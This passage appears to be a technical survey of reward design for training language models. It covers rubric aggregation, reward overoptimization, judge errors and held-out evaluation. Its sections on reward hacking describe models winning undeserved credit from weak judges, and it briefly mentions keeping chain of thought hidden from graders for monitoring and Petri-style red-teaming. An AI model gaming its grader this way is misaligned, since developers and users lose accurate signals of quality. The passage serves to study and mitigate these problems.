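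The table applies three rules to the explanations in the running example, with advantages in brackets. The grouped version puts criteria 1, 2 and 5 together under "using the program" and criteria 3 and 4 under "understanding the code". In the last column, only criterion 1 (the example call) is essential.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups | Essential first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (+0.78) | 0.75 (+0.70) | 0.90 (+0.76) |
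| B | 0.50 (−0.47) | 0 (−0.98) | 0.50 (−0.25) |
| C | 1.00 (+1.09) | 1.00 (+1.26) | 1.00 (+1.02) |
| D | 0.20 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.98) | 0 (−1.52) |

B meets one criterion in each group but completes neither group, so grouping gives it the same grade as D. The essential-first rule still gives them different grades, because B's example call works and D has no example call.

Yu and colleagues also stretch the scores on each criterion within a group of responses. When a program measures how closely a transcribed text matches the original, a response with one mistake and a response with ten may both score above 0.9, and stretching widens the gap between them. If every response scores below a set threshold, the stretched scores stay at or below 0.5, so the best response in a failing group cannot earn full credit.

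They trained a 30-billion-parameter vision model on three datasets and compared their method with a reward for correct final answers only. The average score on 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training:

| Training data | Final answer only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but small. For both rewards, Yu and colleagues reported scores from the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, so the trained models' scores are probably all somewhat too high. The comparison also changes the criteria, the grading and the aggregation at once, so it doesn't show how much the essential-first rule contributed.

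### Weights learned from the verdicts

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the developer's weights with estimates of how much each verdict reveals. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where a student's answers to questions of varying difficulty serve as evidence of ability. Here the "questions" are criteria and the "student" is a response. The probability that a response of quality *z* meets a criterion is

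$$P = \Phi\bigl(a\,(z - b)\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty *b* is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and new verdicts update it during training. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

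This method can distinguish responses that a weighted sum treats as equal. B meets criteria 1 and 4 and earns 5 points, the same as an explanation that met criteria 2 and 3 would earn. Suppose the first four criteria are equally difficult (*b* = 0) and have discriminations of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the prior is a standard normal distribution. The estimated quality is about +0.08 for B and −0.08 for the other explanation, because B met the criterion with the highest discrimination. In a group of only these two, GRPO would turn this tiny gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so errors in the estimates could matter a great deal.

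With Qwen3.5-4B, the method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so the evidence that the method improves answers is weak.

The reduction in grading work is more convincing. The same estimates show which criteria are worth judging for a given group of responses. When the judge checked only the most informative half, the model scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO and the full rubric. On the medical and science data, this cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29%.

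The method assumes that all criteria reflect a single underlying quality. This is doubtful when criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do. A learned weight also measures how informative a criterion is, which is different from how important it is. If the rubric included a criterion for warning about personal data, and good and bad explanations were equally likely to meet it, the criterion would have low discrimination and hardly affect the reward. A developer who considers such a criterion indispensable should enforce it separately, with a gate or a limit. Finally, the main results measure how many criteria the model meets. In the medical experiment, that kind of score rose while the answers got worse.

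### Atomic or grouped criteria?

Separate criteria with a plain sum can work well. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts from ComplexConstraints, their collection of complicated instructions for tasks such as business writing and scheduling. Each prompt had 10 to 40 criteria, and the reward was the share that the response met. Results on new prompts and on two benchmarks by other teams were as follows:

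| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on new ComplexConstraints prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Tasks passed on AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed on MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |

A sample of responses showed no general loss of quality. These figures come from a single run, and Mehta and colleagues did not compare their criteria with grouped ones or with criteria written under other rules. Their reward formula also allows bonuses and penalties, but this experiment used neither.

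The type of task probably explains much of the contrast with the medical results. In ComplexConstraints, the criteria describe what the user asked for, directly or by implication, so a response that meets 28 of 30 is close to what the user wanted. Many medical criteria list things a good answer might mention, and an answer can mention most of them and still get the decision wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compared four subjects, using general criteria such as whether the response addresses the main request first and avoids repetition. The table gives the change in this score from the untrained model:

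| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric did better in all four, but the weighted sum did harm in only three. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered just 2.6 points, so the rewriting mattered too. On ResearchQA, a science benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9, slightly above ProRubric's 61.1.

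Grouping weakens the learning signal, as any gate does. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets. Grouping also compounds the judge's errors if a developer computes a group's result from separate verdicts. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, independently of one another, a perfect answer fails a group of eight criteria 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). ProRubric avoids this by having the judge give one verdict on the whole group, but then the record doesn't show which criterion failed.

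A developer can reduce both problems by keeping groups small and grading each group from 0 to 3. Requirements that are useful on their own, such as the instructions in a business letter, can stay separate. Criteria belong in a group when meeting only some of them is of little use, as when an answer names the right emergency department but tells the patient there is no hurry.

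## How can one tell whether quality is rising along with the score?

In the medical experiment, the model's answers got worse while its rubric score rose. The researchers could see this because they had kept the physicians' criteria out of training. A developer who trains on the customer-records rubric also needs a second measurement that plays no part in training. If the average explanation grade rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the explanations may have become clearer, or the model may have learned what the judge tends to reward, and the developer can't tell which from the grade alone.

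### Why optimization weakens a metric

Every grade combines the quality of an answer with some grading error. When a developer picks out the answers with the highest grades, they get good answers, but also answers whose errors happened to be favorable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If quality *X* and error *Z* are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

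$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If both vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better.

Random error of this kind makes gains look too large, but it cannot make quality fall, because expected quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the error depends on what the model does. Suppose a judge slightly favors longer explanations. This hardly matters while all explanations are 100 to 200 words long. Once training has pushed them to 2,000 words, the judge still awards points for length, but users can no longer find the instructions.

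Gao and colleagues measured the effect using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters, who were too expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the small reward models and scored its responses with the large one. The small model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, which they call *overoptimization*.

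For reinforcement learning, a short formula described the large model's score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast optimization erodes the gain. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at *d* ≈ 4.5 with a gain of 1.8, and the gain is gone by *d* ≈ 12. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Lowering β to 0.3 in this example moves the peak to *d* ≈ 10 and raises the gain to 3.1, so a better grader lets training continue for longer before quality falls, but does not remove the peak.

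Penalizing drift from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the trained models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

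### The same curve with rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for overoptimization in training on rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell more than 21 points from its peak.

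A gap between two judges' scores proves little, because one judge may be more lenient. But a constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it cannot explain why one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change, so they also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

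Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every response in a group. The table shows the stronger judge's scores with and without a dropout rate of about 50%:

| Training data | Peak, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

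Dropout slowed the decline, but stopping near the peak would have given better results than continuing to train with dropout. The developer could not have used the training reward to decide when to stop, because late in medical training it was about 98% with or without dropout.

### How much new credit is undeserved?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem one criterion at a time in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of three other judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts. These grades were not used in training.

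The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria and prompts, and *w* is a criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and *J* is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits three criteria weighted 4, 2 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the last two, the rate is 3/7, or 43%.

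| Subject | Training judge | Undeserved credit before training, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 4.8% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | Weak | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19% to 28% |

A judge that mostly agrees with a panel before training can still be unfit to train against. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority in 82.9% of its verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers, but by the end of training, about two thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Undeserved credit rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not confined to small models.

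The rate is a share, so it can rise either because undeserved credit becomes more common or because the model has little left to learn. Other measurements confirm that quality stopped improving with the weak judge. The panel's own medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter, but the scores they list work out to a fifth. With the strong judge, the model reached 31.9% on HealthBench and stayed close to that.

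The results for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because it agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. The contrast between weak and strong judges is more reliable than the figure of 15% to 21%, although each condition had only one training run.

### Three kinds of judge error

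Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and had language models classify the cause. The examples below apply their categories to the customer-records request:

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The explanation covers three of four technical terms, and the judge accepts that it explains every one |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The explanation never says what happens if no customer matches, but the judge infers it from context |
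| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The explanation mentions error handling in general, and the judge accepts this as covering a missing customer |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type's share of the errors was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. The grading prompt already told the judges to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so clearer instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Before training, a developer can test for these errors by writing answers that deserve to fail in each of the three ways and checking whether the judge rejects them.

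### A check that needs no judge

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The developer shows the model the rubric, has it write ten responses to each test prompt, and then measures how likely the model would have been to write the same responses without the rubric:

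$$\Delta = \text{average of } \bigl[\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\bigr]$$

The logarithms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more likely when the model is given the rubric. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training teaches the model to follow the rubric without being given it, the gap moves towards zero.

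In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. A developer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop training.

The check works because the model could already follow a rubric that it could see. Before training, the panel gave its medical answers a score of 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt and 0.25 when it was not. For the same reason, the check cannot detect faults in the rubric. If the rubric encourages long answers, the gap closes as the model learns to write them.

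### Judges who do not see the rubric

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. When the panel judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared whole answers without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what they objected to:

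| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Overall quality fell by about 2.3 points when the training judge was weak and by about 1 point when it was strong.

The judges in the comparison without the rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favor the original model's shorter answers. Human readers without such instructions might have preferred those answers less often.

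One possible explanation for the reversal is that the rubrics put little weight on avoiding mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% to checking for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

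Longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "should contain" criteria tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. This suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others.

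The best evidence for the second explanation is that grouping the medical criteria helped even when their wording stayed the same. The good results from a single overall rating are less conclusive, because an overall rating may also fill gaps in the rubric. A judge who rates a whole answer can mark it down for rambling even if no criterion mentions rambling.

The same paper also supports the first explanation, because adding a criterion for focus to the plain weighted sum helped almost as much as grouping did. In science, grouping alone helped little, so the sum cannot be the whole explanation there.

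The two faults probably reinforce each other. A summed score rewards the model for every extra item, and without penalties in the rubric, the model loses no points for adding them. A developer should therefore fix both, starting with a criterion for focus because that is the simpler change. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test either remedy in their own training runs, and they present the link between the rubrics' content and the decline as a correlation.

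Another approach is to keep revising the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model alongside the policy to write criteria. It rewards that model for criteria that separate the current answers, cover different qualities, stay close to an existing rubric and help the policy improve its answers. This addresses a weakness of fixed rubrics, since a criterion that every answer meets provides no signal in GRPO. But if the rubric changes during training, a score of 0.8 means different things at step 100 and step 300, so the developer needs a fixed test outside training even more.

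### Keeping some metrics out of training

These experiments suggest dividing the harness's metrics into three sets. For the customer-records assistant, the division could look like this:

| Set | Use | Possible metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Calculate rewards and penalties | Visible tests, security scanner, rubric grades from the training judge |
| Selection | Choose a checkpoint or settings | New prompts, hidden tests, the same rubric with a different judge, comparisons of whole answers |
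| Final | Estimate the quality of the chosen model, once | Fresh prompts, a second security scanner, people trying to run and understand the programs |

The selection metrics should differ from the training metrics in ways that help locate a fault. If the score falls only on new prompts, the model has probably learned habits specific to the training prompts. If it falls with a new judge but the same rubric, the fault is probably in the training judge. If judges prefer the trained model when they use the rubric and the original model when they don't, the fault is probably in the rubric or in the rule that combines its verdicts.

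The new judge should come from a different model family. In the medical experiment, a judge related to the training judge also detected a decline in appropriateness, but a smaller one. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, the related judge passed answers from the trained model that the outside judge failed, compared with about a quarter before training.

The same argument applies to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during training so that it stays useful for detecting misbehaviour.

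### How selection wears out a metric

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is also a form of optimization. It is much weaker than training, because the developer picks from a few finished models instead of adjusting one to raise the score. But it still favors checkpoints whose scores happen to overstate their quality, and this effect grows as more checkpoints are compared.

Suppose every checkpoint has a true quality of 0.70, and the selection set measures quality with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be:

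| Checkpoints compared | Average score of the winner | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.745 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.70 |

A developer who tries ten sets of weights and saves ten checkpoints from each has 100 checkpoints to compare, and the winner appears 0.05 better than it is. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and therefore the false gain. But more prompts don't correct a judge's systematic errors, and repeated selection also favors checkpoints that benefit from those errors.

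In *Autorubric*, which presents a tool for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complicated instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two passes. The developers could see this problem from the training score alone, unlike overoptimization, in which that score keeps rising while quality falls.

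Rao and Callison-Burch measured ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts and chose the best, from step 25. It scored 0.795, a gain of 0.039 over the original model's 0.756. But they used the same 81 prompts to choose the checkpoint and to estimate its gain, which they list as a limitation.

The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain, which allows a rough estimate of the selection bias. If half of the corresponding variance comes from the checkpoint's own score and the errors are independent, the best of ten checkpoints would appear to gain about 0.02 even if none had improved. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but selection could still account for a substantial part of the gain. When the researchers generated new responses and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain was 0.023 and no longer statistically significant.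 This test changed both the judge and the responses, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from selection.

A final test set avoids this bias only if the developer uses it once. If a disappointing result leads the developer to change the rubric and train again, the set has become a selection set, and the next version needs fresh prompts. The same condition applies to the confidence bounds for a limit on security flaws.

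### Tests that reject correct answers

A metric can be independent of training and still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a solution has to pass tests that check whether it fixes the reported problem and others that check whether it breaks anything else. Some tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific or unrelated to the problem, so they could reject correct solutions. OpenAI created the Verified version to remove such faults.

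In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that many faulty problems remained in the benchmark. The company audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no correct solution could pass the faulty tests, a model that solved problems properly could score at most about 84%, so much of the apparent room for improvement did not exist.

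When a test rejects correct programs, training discourages good work and may reward programs that happen to match details the test's author had in mind. A developer who uses such a test to choose between models can discard the better one. Undeserved credit affects training differently, because a model can learn to seek it out, which makes the error more common as training goes on.

A replacement benchmark can also be flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Before relying on a held-out test, a developer should therefore read a sample of the answers it rejects, especially on problems that every model fails.

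## What changes when the optimizer reads the whole report?

GRPO receives only a number for each answer, without the information about what went wrong that a developer can often find by reading the answers a test rejects. Some newer optimizers are language models that read scores, error messages and graders' comments, and then propose a new prompt, program or training method. Such an optimizer can act on the comment "user input goes unchecked into a database query" before anyone has decided how many points to deduct for the flaw.

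The developer still needs a rule for combining metrics, but at a different stage. In GRPO, the combined score determines what the model learns. An optimizer that reads the whole report uses the report to propose a change and the combined score to decide whether to keep it.

### Revising a prompt from written feedback

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present an optimizer that rewrites the prompts of an AI system and leaves the model's weights alone. The developer supplies a simple starting prompt, a metric and a feedback function. This function returns a score together with text, such as compiler errors or the rubric criteria that an answer failed. GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and repeats these steps until its budget of runs is spent:

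1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the system with this prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks, and collect the transcripts, scores and text.
3. Show all of this to a language model, which looks for the instructions that led to failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and drop it if the average score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every selection task.

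At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set. This second set is necessary because a revision can easily pass step 4 by luck. With a batch of three pass-or-fail tasks and a 50% chance of success on each, a revision that changes nothing beats the old prompt 34% of the time.

In one experiment, a system searched for documents twice to answer each question. The starting prompt told the model only to turn the question and a summary of the first results into a new query. GEPA's version told it to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a parish and the question asked about the wider region, the query should name the region.

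Written feedback can also include advice on fixing a fault. In an early trial on programs for AMD's AI chips, the feedback function used compiler errors to find the relevant sections of technical manuals. The programs that GPT-4o wrote without GEPA used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Access to the manuals alone raised this to 16.33%, and GEPA raised it to 30.52%.

### Keeping several best prompts

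GEPA does not always continue from the prompt with the best average. It keeps every prompt that is best on at least one selection task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and picks among them in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. Suppose three prompts for the coding assistant have these scores:

| Prompt | Look up a record | Update a record | Export records | Delete a record | Average |
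|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

A search that follows the best average would continue only from prompt 2. GEPA starts from prompt 1 half the time and from prompts 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each, so it can still build on prompt 3's instructions for exports. This applies the Pareto idea from the discussion of weights to tasks instead of metrics.

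Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which prompts to continue from, keeping the rest of the method the same. Continuing from the single best prompt raised the average score on four tasks by 6.1 points, and continuing from the four best overall raised it by 5.1. GEPA's own approach, which keeps every prompt that was best on at least one task, raised it by 12.4. All three had written feedback available, so about half of GEPA's gain in this test came from how it chose prompts. That choice requires a score for each task, so a harness that reports only averages would not support it.

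### Comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
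| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

The average rose from about 45 to 55 with GEPA and to 49 with GRPO. GRPO did better than GEPA only on AIME, by fewer than two of the 30 problems. GEPA used most of its runs on the selection set and needed 79 to 737 feedback runs to find its best prompts.

These results make GEPA attractive when runs are expensive or when a developer cannot change the model's weights. They do not show how much the written feedback contributed, because GEPA and GRPO differ in almost every other way. GRPO changed weights and GEPA changed instructions, and a task such as a second search may benefit more from a good instruction. The main GRPO runs also trained only a small set of added weights, though Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when GRPO could change all of the model's weights.

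### Named metrics and cheap tests

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs. The user provides a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs each new version and returns a set of named scores. By convention, higher is better for every score. Language models see earlier programs with their scores and propose edits, and the system stores the results for later rounds.

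A second metric can guide the search when the main one stops improving. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the harness measured the fewest multiplications each program reached and the share of random starting points from which it reached that number. A program that reaches 49 multiplications from 40% of its starts is a better basis for further work than one that does so from 10%, although both have the same main score. AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting in 56 years.

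Novikov and colleagues report that extra metrics often improve the result even on the one metric the user cares about. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different metrics contain different ideas, so the language model sees more varied examples.

Evaluating one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run shorter tests first and continue only if the results are promising. If a one-hour test rejects 80% of programs, the average computing time per program falls from 100 hours to 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 hours. But the short test may reject a program that would have done well on the full one. A developer can check for this by occasionally running the full test on rejected programs.

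Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, advises starting with a weighted sum and offers separate, named scores as the alternative. The harness in Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* returns a total along with the separate scores and penalties.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score such as −10,000 for programs that fail a basic validity check. This is harmless in a search that only ranks candidates. In GRPO, if one of four answers scored −10,000, the other three would have almost identical advantages of +0.58, and training would no longer distinguish between them. A developer who moves a harness between the two kinds of optimizer should therefore check its penalties first.

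### How much the detail helps

Newer optimizers can read more than scores. *Meta-Harness* (2026) searches for better versions of the software around a model, such as its prompts, memory and order of calls. ("Harness" here means that software, not an evaluation harness.) According to *HERO* (2026), *Meta-Harness* uses a coding agent that studies the source code, transcripts and scores of earlier candidates before writing the next one.

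Experiments that remove some of this material give mixed results. *MoMHa* (2026), which optimizes such software for accuracy, safety and token use, varied the feedback on one artificial text-classification task:

| Feedback | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 41.0% |
| Scores and a written summary | 34.9% |
| Full transcripts | 57.0% |

Giving the optimizer a summary worked worse than giving it no text. According to the paper, this was probably because the summaries didn't identify which of several model calls had failed, so the optimizer rewrote too much instead of repairing one step.

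*AReaL-TIK* (2026) found a much smaller effect when it optimized low-level code for language models. The full system made the code 2.52 times as fast. When the optimizer saw only whether the code was correct and its total running time, the code was still 2.44 to 2.46 times as fast. Hiding the numerical requirements while still enforcing them had a similarly small effect. But both restricted versions used more tokens than the full system, presumably because the optimizer had to discover by trial and error what it could otherwise have read.

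Accurate feedback may also help an optimizer reach an answer sooner without making the answer better. *REFLEX* (2026) tested this on Acrobot, a standard control problem. The optimizer reached the target with 9.2 fewer model calls when it had correct evidence about how earlier attempts had behaved than when that evidence was shuffled, and with 4.0 fewer than when it was blank. This suggests that wrong evidence slows the optimizer more than no evidence. The final score was not significantly better than without a critic.

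The optimizer's results also depend on which examples it reads. *AdaGEPA* (2026) replaced GEPA's random batches with selected ones. On AIME, selecting the whole batch by a simple rule lowered the score by 1.6 correct answers, while selecting only one example in each batch lowered it by 0.4. A report that contains only the failures a developer finds interesting may therefore be less useful than a random sample.

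### Automated researchers with a score and a gate

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how a complete set of rewards, limits and hidden tests works with optimizers of this kind. Anthropic's automated researchers, which are agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, were given the job of training small open models to behave better. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on one type of failure. Each proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and read the results before proposing the next.

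The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark *b*, the harness calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents then had to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Fractions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.33, which is lower than the 0.4 a method would score by closing 0.4 of every gap. If a method leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, its score is zero.

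To protect general ability, a gate rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge (MMLU), arithmetic (GSM8K) or instruction-following (IFEval) lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the intervals were wide, and a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the gate to reject a method. IFEval scores fell in all ten of the reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The gate therefore ruled out a collapse, but the claim that the methods preserve capabilities overstates the results.

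The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks, the model's current result on each and a hint about what would improve it. After each attempt they received the total, the fraction closed on every benchmark and the gate's verdict. They never saw test questions, and a separate user account kept the data of one further benchmark out of their reach. (The main text says the briefing never mentioned this benchmark, while an appendix says the briefing noted that one existed.)

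The ten targets were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For all ten, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

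They also used Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. Methods near the middle of the ranking did about as well, with ratings of 2.5 and 5.4, so scoring higher than that improved the audit ratings little or not at all. Claude models played both roles in Petri, so this check is less independent of the agents than one done by people would be.

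### Why several metrics mattered

Chen and colleagues also ran the search with one benchmark instead of several. For prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two benchmarks the agents no longer saw, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three larger runs on jailbreaks also produced almost no average improvement on the other tests. This is stronger evidence for separate metrics than Novikov and colleagues' general observation, because the search found a method that worked more widely only when it used several benchmarks.

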